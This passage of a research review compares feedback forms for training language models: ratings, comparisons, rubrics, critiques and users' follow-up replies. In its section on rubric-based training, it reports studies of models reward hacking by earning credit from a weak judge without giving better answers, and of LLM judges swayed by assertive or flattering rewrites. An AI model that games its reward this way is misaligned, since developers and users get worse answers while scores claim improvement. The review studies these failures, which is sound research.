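Only 14.2% of the pairs are outright reversals, in which the ratings favoured one answer and the comparison favoured the other. In the remaining mismatches, one form gave a tie and the other a winner. When both forms gave a winner, they agreed about two times in three. Outright conflict is therefore less common than the headline figure suggests, but the agreement is still weak. The two forms matched on 40.6% of pairs, compared with the roughly 33% expected by chance if the ratings had been unrelated to the comparisons, with the same overall shares of ties and winners.

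Some of the mismatch must come from differences between people, since different crowdworkers used each form. Even within the comparison group, a fourth person agreed with the pooled judgement of the other three only 62.7% of the time. A follow-up changed less, keeping the 1 to 7 scale of the single ratings but showing annotators both answers side by side, as in a comparison. The preferences implied by these marks were inconsistent with those from the single ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons, so using a scale does not by itself make people consistent. A second round of single ratings would help separate the effect of seeing the other answer from ordinary noise.

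Bansal and colleagues think that people attend to different qualities when rating answers than when comparing them. They asked some annotators for their reasons. In one case, those comparing two answers chose the denser one because the other seemed dull, while those rating the answers marked the denser one down for being dense and not following the instructions. Similarly, draft B of the status email might seem friendly and complete when read alone, but long-winded next to draft A. The mismatches also tended to be close calls, since the ratings were further apart in pairs where ratings and comparisons favoured the same answer.

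The researchers then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. They used feedback from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few human labels. For each of 553 new requests, each reward model chose the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. Human judges then compared or rated the chosen answers against answers from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how far each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate, in percentage points.

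| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared the answers | Gain when people rated the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

A developer who evaluated with comparisons would conclude that training on comparisons works twice as well, while one who evaluated with ratings would see almost no difference. The pattern also appeared when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the evaluator, and when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons before training. Every experiment in this area has this problem, because the evaluation also needs a form of feedback.

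### Which form is easier to mislead

When two forms of feedback disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is right. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested LLM judges (language models that score or compare other models' outputs) on tasks with a known correct result. They wrote 400 requests, each with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as a set number of paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all the rules, then rewrote it to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without breaking any. The researchers told the judges to consider only the formatting rules, so the correct result was a tie.

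Four open models from the Llama and Qwen families judged pairs of answers. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, they gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs. When they compared the answers side by side and were allowed to declare a tie, they did so in only 2% to 7% of cases.

A second test used open-ended questions from MT-Bench, a standard set for evaluating chatbots. The researchers recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles while keeping its facts, and asked the judge again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when judges compared the answers directly and 9% when they scored each one separately. All three styles had about the same effect.

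The researchers also paired an answer that followed all the formatting rules with a more assertive one that broke some of them. The judges' comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the assertive answer broke only one or two rules, while the scores they gave each answer separately remained about as accurate as before. This effect could distort public rankings of models. When the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but moved less in one based on scores.

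The tests with formatting rules are better evidence than the one on MT-Bench. An open-ended question has no correct winner, so a flipped preference there shows only that style affected the judge. Scores on a seven-point scale may also change less under distraction partly because the scale is coarse, which would make it miss small but real differences. The tests also involved no human judges. Still, the results complicate the usual case for comparisons, which Christiano and colleagues chose because people answered them more consistently. With LLM judges, comparisons were easier to manipulate.

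Tripathi and colleagues also checked whether judges' preferences between two answers depended on a third. They asked Llama models to rank three answers, then replaced one. The replacement reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases. The usual exponential formula for choices rules out any systematic effect of this kind, just as it rules out the behaviour of the labeller who never picks the curtest email.

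### Six types of feedback in simulation

Ratings and comparisons are only two of the possible forms of feedback. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained reward models on six types and used each model to train a policy in ten simulated environments: six with a walking, running or swimming body, one with a robot arm and three with driving tasks. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward and from policies already expert at the task. The experiments involved no people or language models.

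| Type | What the program supplied |
|---|---|
| Rating | A mark from 1 to 10 for a short stretch of behaviour |
| Comparison | Which of two stretches earned more reward |
| Demonstration | A stretch of behaviour by an expert policy |
| Correction | An expert's improved version of a particular stretch |
| Description | A score for a group of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive preference | Which of two such groups was better |

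Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, but demonstrations did best for the swimmer. In every environment, at least one other type of feedback matched or beat comparisons. In three environments, some types trained policies as good as the experts. In others, including the swimmer and a four-legged "ant", every type did far worse than the true reward.

Adding errors to the feedback also affected rewards learned from descriptions the least. Those learned from ratings and comparisons drifted further from the true reward. A close match to the true reward did not guarantee a good policy. On the humanoid body, rewards learned from demonstrations correlated poorly with the true reward but still trained a policy to nearly expert level. For the ant, the correlation was high but performance was poor.

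Combining feedback types had mixed results. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single type on a running task but did no better than the average single type on a walking task. In preliminary trials on the running task, every pair of types that excluded corrections did better than either type alone. Adding corrections, the weakest type on that task, made the combinations perform worse. Using more kinds of feedback can therefore worsen the result if nobody knows which kinds are reliable.

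Descriptions worked well in the experiment, but Metz and colleagues acknowledge that they would be hard to collect in practice. The program sorted all the recorded situations and actions into 10,000 groups and supplied the average true reward of each. A person would have to give a sensible number to each of thousands of clusters of joint angles and speeds. The experiment also used the same number of items for every type of feedback, although a comparison takes a person much less time than a demonstration. It shows that comparisons have no built-in advantage as training data, but it doesn't show which form a developer should ask people for.

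### Written critiques

A natural reply to these results is that developers should keep asking people for feedback but use a better form. One candidate is the written critique, in which a labeller explains what is wrong with an output. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, developed a way to train on such critiques that they call imitation learning from language feedback. It works as follows:

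1. The model answers a request, and a person writes a critique of the answer.
2. A language model receives the request, the answer and the critique, and writes several revisions.
3. A selection step picks the revision that best incorporates the critique.
4. Developers train the model to produce that revision from the request alone, and can then start again with the improved model.

The method uses critiques without converting them into numbers. Scheurer and colleagues tested it on summaries, where it improved as they added data and did better than training on human-written summaries. Combining critiques and comparisons worked better than using either alone.

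A critique gives the reason for a judgement. If a labeller writes "you left out the delay" about draft C, the revision will mention the delay and need not change anything else. But the training example omits the critique and contains only the request and the revised email, so the model still has to infer from many such examples that bad news belongs in a status report.

People must also write a new critique for each output, which takes much longer than comparing outputs. Hired labellers also can't give reasons that only the user knows. They can see that the delay is missing, but they don't know that this particular user wants money kept out of emails to the manager.

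### Rubrics as rewards

The other candidate is the rubric, a list of criteria for judging answers to one particular request. Rubrics break "is this good?" into narrower questions, and much of the recent work on training models for tasks that a program can't check uses them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the basic method. Each criterion j has a weight w_j, and an LLM judge marks it as met (c_j = 1) or not met (c_j = 0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

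$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. Here is an invented rubric for the status email, assuming that draft A mentions the delay early and draft C gives the launch date.

| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that testing is a week late | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
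| Says that the launch is still on 14 May | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the delay in the first two sentences | 0.7 | Yes | No | No |
| Has no more than five sentences | 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Invents no facts | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **1.00** | **0.74** | **0.56** |

The rubric separates draft A from draft B, which the pass/fail mark couldn't do, and shows why B lost points. But it also gives draft C more than half marks, even though that email leaves out the most important fact, because C earns credit on the other criteria.

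Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. In one experiment they trained on part of HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, and tested on another part.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| LLM judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
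| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

In these rubric runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10, which generally worked better than the weighted sum. The reward was therefore still a Likert rating, and the improvement came from telling the judge what to look for. The reference answer mattered too, since without one the rubric was only 0.3 points better than a plain rating that used one.

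HealthBench uses rubrics, so these results may partly reflect the same match between training and evaluation that Bansal and colleagues found with comparisons. GPT-4o-mini also judged responses in both training and evaluation in the main experiments. A multiple-choice science test avoids this problem because its questions have fixed answers. The best rubric method beat the plain rating by up to 7% in relative terms on that test, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

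*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to everyday requests. For each of 130,000 requests, a language model used good and bad answers to write a checklist of ways an answer could fail. An LLM judge scored pairs of answers on every item, with help from small programs for checks such as word counts. The weighted scores determined which answer was preferred, and the model was trained on these preferences with DPO.

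Checklists were the only method tested that improved the model on all five benchmarks. They raised its scores by 4 points on FollowBench and 6 on InFoBench, which both test whether models follow detailed instructions. A leading conventional reward model did much better on one test of general conversation, but made the model worse on two tests of instruction-following.

Rubrics can also supplement a program's check of an answer. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, researchers have found that combining rewards from rubrics and program checks works better than using either alone. Some rubrics for mathematics penalise faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, which a pass/fail check of the answer would accept.

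### Satisfying the rubric without improving the answer

Later experiments found that models can learn to satisfy a rubric without giving better answers, a form of reward hacking. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Either the judge is wrong about whether an answer meets the criteria, or the rubric leaves something out.

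To study the first, they trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then took the criteria that each model newly satisfied according to the judge it was trained with, and used three frontier models to check those verdicts. The table gives the share that all three rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
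|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training with the weak judge, the model mostly learned to get credit it hadn't earned. Its HealthBench score peaked partway through training and then fell by a quarter of what it had gained, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving. The weak judge's errors fell into three groups of similar size. It gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion with several requirements, for something the answer only implied, or for a statement on roughly the right topic. For example, any of these errors might lead it to credit an email that said "testing is still under way" with reporting the delay. The stronger judge made the same kinds of error, but about a seventh as many.

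A better judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, evaluators who had the rubric preferred its answers, while evaluators without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this happened because their rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, which encourages long answers full of claims, but their evidence is correlational.

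*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger effect in medical consultations. Training on a rubric raised the coverage of required points by 5 percentage points, but appropriateness, which the reward did not include, fell by 28 points to less than half its starting level. LLM judges from two families compared the answers without seeing any rubric. One chose the untrained model's answer about two times in three, and the other nearly every time. These are judgements by language models, but the damage appeared at both model sizes and in every repetition.

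Researchers have proposed several fixes. Viswanathan and colleagues noticed early on that their model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so they added an item to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly and suit its context. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training starts. It also describes another method, Rubric Dropout, which randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. All three methods can make a rubric harder to exploit, but only the added checklist item provides more information about what people want, and that item is the same for every request.

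### Who writes the criteria

Each request still needs a mostly new rubric. Gunjal and colleagues used one generic list for every question, with items such as "the response is concise", and it did worse than rubrics written for each question because it missed what each question required. Language models can do much of this writing. When given a reference answer, they wrote rubrics that trained a model about as well as those written by people.

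But that moves part of the work to whoever supplies the reference answer. Rubric writers also have trouble foreseeing mistakes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria about pitfalls, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%, possibly because the model that wrote those criteria had not anticipated the errors that mattered. The likely errors also change as the policy learns, so a rubric written before training can become outdated.

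A request for a status email usually has no reference answer. A language model could use the request to write a rubric that lists the three facts, a sensible length and a professional tone. It could not include the user's wish to keep the budget out of emails to the manager unless the user had mentioned it before. The user may not think of this until a draft mentions the budget, and by then they are more likely to reply to the draft than to edit the rubric.

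## Learning from what users say next

A user who answers a draft email with "leave out the budget" wants a better version and probably isn't thinking about training. But the chat log now contains both the draft and a reason the user disliked it. Several groups of researchers have trained language models on replies like this, without asking users to fill in a form.

### How often users comment on an answer

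In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) checked how common such replies are in the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models. They found 101 pieces of feedback and sorted them into five categories. The example replies below are invented.

| Category | Cases | Example reply to a status email |
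|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 37 | "Write to my manager about the move, including the delay" |
| Points out an error and corrects it | 18 | "No, the launch is on 14 May" |
| Points out an error without correcting it | 13 | "That's wrong" |
| Asks for clarification | 24 | "Does the delay affect the launch?" |
| Praises or thanks | 9 | "Perfect, thank you" |

After offensive and non-English conversations were removed, 223 remained. The 101 cases of feedback came from 77 of these, or about 35%. Users of older systems seem to have given less feedback. In 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, an earlier team found only 11 cases, although they found 48 errors that users could have complained about.

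Finding feedback automatically is harder. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the five definitions to Mixtral, an open language model, and had it search the same conversations. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were right, and missed 43 of the 101 real cases, but it never confused praise with criticism. Mixtral needed the categories to find feedback that users had given without a form. When the researchers instead asked it for passages that revealed the user's satisfaction, with a score from 1 to 5, it flagged 693 passages, and none matched the real cases.

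With the five categories, the method extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback from the whole collection. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,400 answers that users had praised, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's 78% of the time. But the figure was 75% for a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen chats. The original model had never been trained to chat, so training on almost any conversations would have helped.

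Two other teams studied WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to look for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. GPT-4o found at least one sign in 12.8% of the multi-turn conversations, and found dissatisfaction in more than twice as many conversations as satisfaction. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify every user message in the multi-turn conversations.

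| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Renewed attempt with feedback | 26.5% |
| Renewed attempt without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

The two counts differ mainly because Jin and colleagues define feedback more broadly. In one of their examples, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world and then how that world's social classes interpret it. They count the second question as feedback because it shows which angle the user cares about, but it could just as well come from someone who liked the first answer and wanted to know more.

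Praise is rare in all three counts. Jin and colleagues suggest that satisfied users often just end the conversation. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their data is biased because users are more likely to comment when they are unhappy. A developer who relies on these replies will learn much more about failures than about successes.

### Working out whether an answer succeeded

A user's reply can be used to infer whether the previous answer was good. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, using a game played by a person and a model. Both see the same ten abstract shapes. The person describes three to five target shapes, and the model has to select exactly those within 20 turns. During the game, the person makes remarks such as "good" or "deselect the last one".

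The model was IDEFICS2, which has 8 billion parameters and handles both images and text. After some initial training on 25 games between people, it improved in rounds:

1. People play about 330 games with the current model.
2. The original IDEFICS2 rereads the text of each exchange and labels the person's next remark as positive or negative.
3. The researchers keep the actions that drew a positive remark and train the model to repeat them.
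4. The retrained model plays the next round.

The model can label remarks even while it is bad at the game, because recognising "no, not that one" as a rejection doesn't require identifying which shape looks like a bat. Annotators checked a sample of its labels and found that when it labelled a remark positive, the person had been satisfied or neutral more than 90% of the time.

Over six rounds, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%. Pairs of people won every game. To check whether players had just become better at describing shapes, Chen and colleagues brought the first model back alongside the last one. The first model won 33% of its games, which rules out practice by the players as the main explanation. The researchers suspect that the final model, which was specialized, had lost some of its other abilities.

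They also tried learning from negative remarks. In one version, an action earned a reward R of 1 after a positive remark, 0 after a neutral one and −0.1 after a negative one. Training then changed the model's parameters θ in the direction

$$c\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log P(a\mid x)$$

where P(a|x) is the current probability of action a in situation x. For positive and neutral remarks, c is 1. For negative ones, it is the action's current probability divided by its probability during the game. Without this factor, training could go on lowering the logarithm without limit by pushing the action's probability towards zero.

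The versions that used negative remarks did worse than those that ignored them. A player can select and deselect shapes in many ways, so ruling out one action leaves many others to choose from. There are even more possible emails, and the model can't infer what to write instead just from a user's dislike of draft C.

This is awkward for ordinary chats, where explicit praise is rare. A developer could also count users who move on to a new request as satisfied, as the labelling prompt did in the game, but a chat user may change the subject because they have given up. In the game, moving on to the next shape usually meant that the last selection was right.

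The method also reduces "leave out the budget" to the equivalent of a thumbs-down. The user did not have to fill in a form, but a model still converted their reply into the kind of rating a form would collect.

### When a thank-you is misleading

Players in the shape game could see what the model had selected, and had good reason to be blunt. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested a harder case with simulated users. A small model did online shopping tasks by day, and a second model judged from each user's reaction whether the attempt had succeeded. Each night, the small model trained on the attempts judged successful. One version of the judge mistook polite remarks for approval when users had given up. In three of the five runs with this version, performance collapsed after the first night of training.

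A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs performed close to the level of a model trained on the true results. But by day 60, performance had fallen to that of a model that judged its own work, apparently because clear verdicts were scarce.

In a separate test, simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked. The second model read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures that the customer had said thank you for. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably misread fewer remarks. But that would not have helped in this test, because the customers did not know that the task had failed.

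### Turning a complaint into a preference pair

A user's reply can also help produce a better answer. Shi and colleagues built preference pairs from complaints in WildChat, using the answer that drew each complaint as the rejected one. For the preferred answer, GPT-4o summarised what the user wanted, for instance "no mention of money in emails to the manager", and wrote a new answer with that summary in its instructions. In a second version, the model being trained wrote both answers, with the summary provided only for the preferred one. The researchers also told the models to keep the preferred answers safe, because some users complain when a chatbot refuses to do something harmful.

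The resulting set has 20,281 samples. Shi and colleagues used the version written by GPT-4o to train Phi 3, a small open model, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a baseline model. The length-controlled win rate, used throughout this report, corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. After training, Phi 3's win rate rose from 24.3% to 34.9%.

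Most of that gain didn't require users' feedback. As a control, GPT-4o wrote two answers to each of 20,000 requests from a standard training set and chose the better one. Phi 3 reached 32.5% when trained on these pairs. Another model, Qwen 2, did slightly better with the control pairs than with those from WildChat (40.6% against 39.4%).

The users' wishes mattered more on held-out WildChat conversations, where Llama 3 trained on the WildChat pairs beat Llama 3 trained on the control pairs in 45.5% of cases and lost in 38.8%. Its win rate rose to 50.8% when the judge had a list of what the user wanted.

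### RLHI

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). A language model first reads a user's past messages and writes a "persona", a summary of how the user likes to be answered, with up to five points such as "prefers short, plain updates". RLHI then uses one of two methods to make preference pairs.

In *user-guided rewrites*, the model revises its earlier answer based on the user's follow-up. The revision becomes the preferred answer and the original becomes the rejected one. The prompt includes instructions to keep the revision to about the same length and to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise.

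The other method, *user-based rewards*, also works for requests with no follow-up from the user. The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model scores each one with the persona as part of its input. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair.

Both methods then train the policy with a version of DPO that includes the persona p:

$$\text{loss}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x,p)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x,p)}\right)\right]$$

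Here x is the conversation so far, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, as a quantity to maximise.) The persona is the only change from ordinary DPO. If one user objects to budgets in emails, ordinary DPO makes budgets less likely in everybody's emails. With the persona as an input, the policy can learn to leave budgets out only for users known to want that.

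The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ran a control for each method. In one, the model wrote new answers without seeing its earlier answers or the users' feedback. In the other, the reward model scored answers without a persona. The first results column below comes from the team's own test on WildChat users, in which OpenAI's o3 judged from a user's persona whether the user would prefer the new answer to ChatGPT's original. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 technical requests.

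| Training | WildChat users | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward model without persona | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model with persona | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

The 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, the most striking result, is not evidence for learning from users. The same training without personas reached 77.0%, so nearly all of the improvement came from optimising against the reward model. AlpacaEval has no individual users, so personas could not have helped much. On the WildChat test, rewriting without seeing the feedback added 13.8 points, and seeing it added another 5.7. Giving the trained model the persona when it answered raised its score further, from 52.0 to 54.9.

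In a small study, ten people preferred the two RLHI models' answers to the original Llama's 73% and 74% of the time. They did not compare RLHI with the controls, so the study can't show how much the users' feedback contributed.

DPO worked better than imitating the preferred answers. Training on conversations from 1,268 users also worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten users.

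### Simulated users who check mathematics

Jin and colleagues also tested user-guided rewrites on reasoning. They had no public collection of real users correcting a model's mathematics, so they simulated the corrections using PRM800K, a set of model-written solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. They sampled 10,000 faulty solutions, and for each one a simulated user pointed to the first mistake with a remark such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The model then revised the solution. They used no personas in this experiment.

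| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva (mathematics) | 20.2 | 25.4 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 14.5 | 18.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 26.3 | 33.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 44.9 | 50.1 |
| **Average** | **26.5** | **31.8** |

The experiment suggests that a model can learn from being told where an error is, without being given the correction. But the simulated remarks were annotators' right/wrong marks turned into sentences, so they always pointed to the marked step. A real user who needs help with a problem may not be able to find the mistake. The results also don't include a control in which the model rewrote its solutions without the remarks, so some of the gain may have come from practice on mathematics.

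### Replies to another model's answers

The WildChat experiments have a more basic problem. Jin and colleagues did not want to train Llama on ChatGPT's writing, so they kept only the users' messages and had Llama regenerate the assistant's side of each conversation. The users' follow-ups therefore respond to answers that are no longer in the data.

Suppose ChatGPT's email mentioned the budget and the user wrote "leave out the budget". If Llama's email never mentioned it, the feedback doesn't apply to that email. The rewrite may then differ from the original only in incidental ways, but DPO will still train the policy to prefer it. Other feedback is more likely to apply to both emails. A request for a more formal tone makes sense after almost any casual draft, and both models may well make the same mistakes.

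This mismatch probably weakened the signal, so RLHI might do better with users' reactions to the model's own answers. But the experiment doesn't show that, and many follow-ups may have worked simply as extra instructions for writing a better answer. The problem mainly affects user-guided rewrites, since user-based rewards depend on follow-ups only through the personas.

### The reward model inside RLHI

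Jin and colleagues found users' feedback noisy, and sometimes harmful or inconsistent with what the user had asked for earlier. They therefore filtered the rewrites with Athene-RM-8B, a conventional reward model. A pair had to pass several tests:

- The rewrite scored no lower than the original, given the persona.
- The rewrite's score was no more than 1 point higher.
- The original scored at least −1.
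- The original had a length of at least 1,878 (presumably characters), because short answers are often a sign of a poor prompt.

If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the first two rules keep only pairs in which the reward model gives the rewrite between a 50% and a 73% chance of being preferred. They exclude pairs in which the scores strongly support the user's preference, as well as those in which the scores contradict it. The length rule would exclude the status email, since three chatty paragraphs would normally be well under 1,878 characters.

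Without the filter, user-guided rewrites improved the score on the WildChat test by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 with it. RLHI still depends on the fixed-form feedback it is meant to replace, through the reward model used to select which of the users' proposed changes count.

The feedback still helped, because a control that went through the same pipeline without it scored 5.7 points lower. But when a user wants something unusual, the pair reaches training only if the reward model can detect the value of that wish from a five-point persona.

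### The model as its own teacher

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, propose a method that needs no reward model or rewritten answers. They start from the observation that a language model can often correct an answer once it has seen the user's reply. They use the model with the reply as a teacher for the same model without it, and call this self-distillation. (In machine learning, distillation means training one model to match another's output probabilities.)

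Suppose the user asks for the status email, and the draft includes the sentence "Testing is a week late and the budget is nearly spent". The user replies "leave out the budget". Training then works as follows:

1. The model calculates the probability of each token in its draft, given only the original request.
2. It calculates them again with the reply added to the request, under a note that this is a future user message to use as a guide.
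3. Training makes tokens more likely if the reply raised their probability, and less likely if the reply lowered it.

For token i of draft y, with conversation x and user reply o, the size of the push is

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where y with the subscript <i stands for the tokens before it. Kleine Buening and colleagues call this the token's advantage. With invented probabilities, and treating each word as one token, it might look like this:

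| Word in the draft | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 0.40 | 0.42 | +0.05 |
| late | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| and | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.39 |
| budget | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 |

The next time a user makes a similar request, the model will be less likely to write "budget", or to continue the sentence after "late". It will be almost as likely as before to mention the delay. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole email, but the user's reply counts mainly against the words they objected to.

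Averaged over the model's own drafts, this update is equivalent to minimising

$$\text{loss}=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,\bar{\pi}(\cdot\mid x,o,y_{<i})\big)$$

The bar means the teacher stays fixed during each update. The loss is zero when the model makes the same predictions with and without the reply.

One of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples is a status email. When the user asked for a formal rewrite, informal words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative advantages. When the user instead asked "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout the email, so the model would have learned almost nothing from that question. This is useful because 40% of user messages in WildChat are new requests. Unrelated replies did sometimes produce small positive advantages, as though changing the subject were mild approval. This resembles the shape game's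 assumption that players who moved on were satisfied, and it carries the same risk.

The paper also gives a theoretical argument that the method implicitly maximises the user's hidden reward, assuming that users choose replies according to the exponential formula and that adding a reply to the prompt works like Bayes' rule. The researchers describe these assumptions as idealised, and the second fits complaints particularly badly. Users are most likely to write "leave out the budget" after an email that mentions the budget, so Bayes' rule would make such emails more probable given that reply. The method works in practice because the prompt tells the model to use the reply as guidance, so the evidence for it is experimental.

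### Results of self-distillation

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 conversations from the WildFeedback dataset, which gave some 50,000 combinations of conversation, answer and user reply. IFEval, in the table, tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
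| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B, before preference training | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, after preference training | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

The gains are mostly small. Qwen3-4B gained the most, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but it was also the model on which the researchers had tuned the learning rate. The other three models gained between 0.9 and 2.6 points. Qwen3-4B also got slightly worse at the mathematics and coding tasks in the last column.

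Training Qwen3-4B to imitate ChatGPT's answers in the same conversations lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%, so the models' improvement did not come from copying ChatGPT.

Unlike RLHI, this experiment kept ChatGPT's original answers, so each reply refers to the answer that the user had read. But the method is designed for on-policy data, in which the model learns from its own answers. Here the model had to evaluate ChatGPT's answers instead, and the researchers describe the result as a biased approximation. Users' replies in old chat logs match only the original answers, so developers lose that match if they have the model in training write new ones. Chen and colleagues avoided this tradeoff because people played with the model they were training, and later systems such as OpenClaw-RL update a model from its own live use.

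Kleine Buening and colleagues did test on-policy training, but with simulated users. One simulated user wanted concise, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time. This rose to more than 95% after 200 exchanges. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. In another test, a model learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

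A model would probably learn more slowly from real users. The researchers instructed the simulated users to comment only on their stated preferences, and the first test used the same model to simulate the user and judge the results. Unlike RLHI's update, this one doesn't use a persona, so it suits a model with a single user better than a shared one.

### Does self-distillation avoid fixed forms?

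Learning from what users say next largely avoids a fixed feedback form during training. Nobody converts the user's reply into a label or a score, and no reward model can override it. The closest thing to a grounding function is the model's own interpretation of the reply, which can account for reasons that no designer listed.

Fixed feedback forms, in this case thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, still had some influence over which conversations the models learned from. The WildFeedback set consists of conversations in which GPT-4o detected one of Shi and colleagues' 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. In an earlier project, GPT-4 had derived those signs from conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

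Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the same number of WildChat conversations chosen at random, which removes this influence.

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 |
| WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 |
| Random WildChat conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 |

Without the filter, the gains on the first two tests shrink by about half, and the third score drops slightly below the starting point. The method can still work, then, and it depends on the filter much less than RLHI depends on its reward model. But the improvements are around one point, so it is hard to be sure that the users' replies caused them. Researchers also dispute how much such replies are worth.

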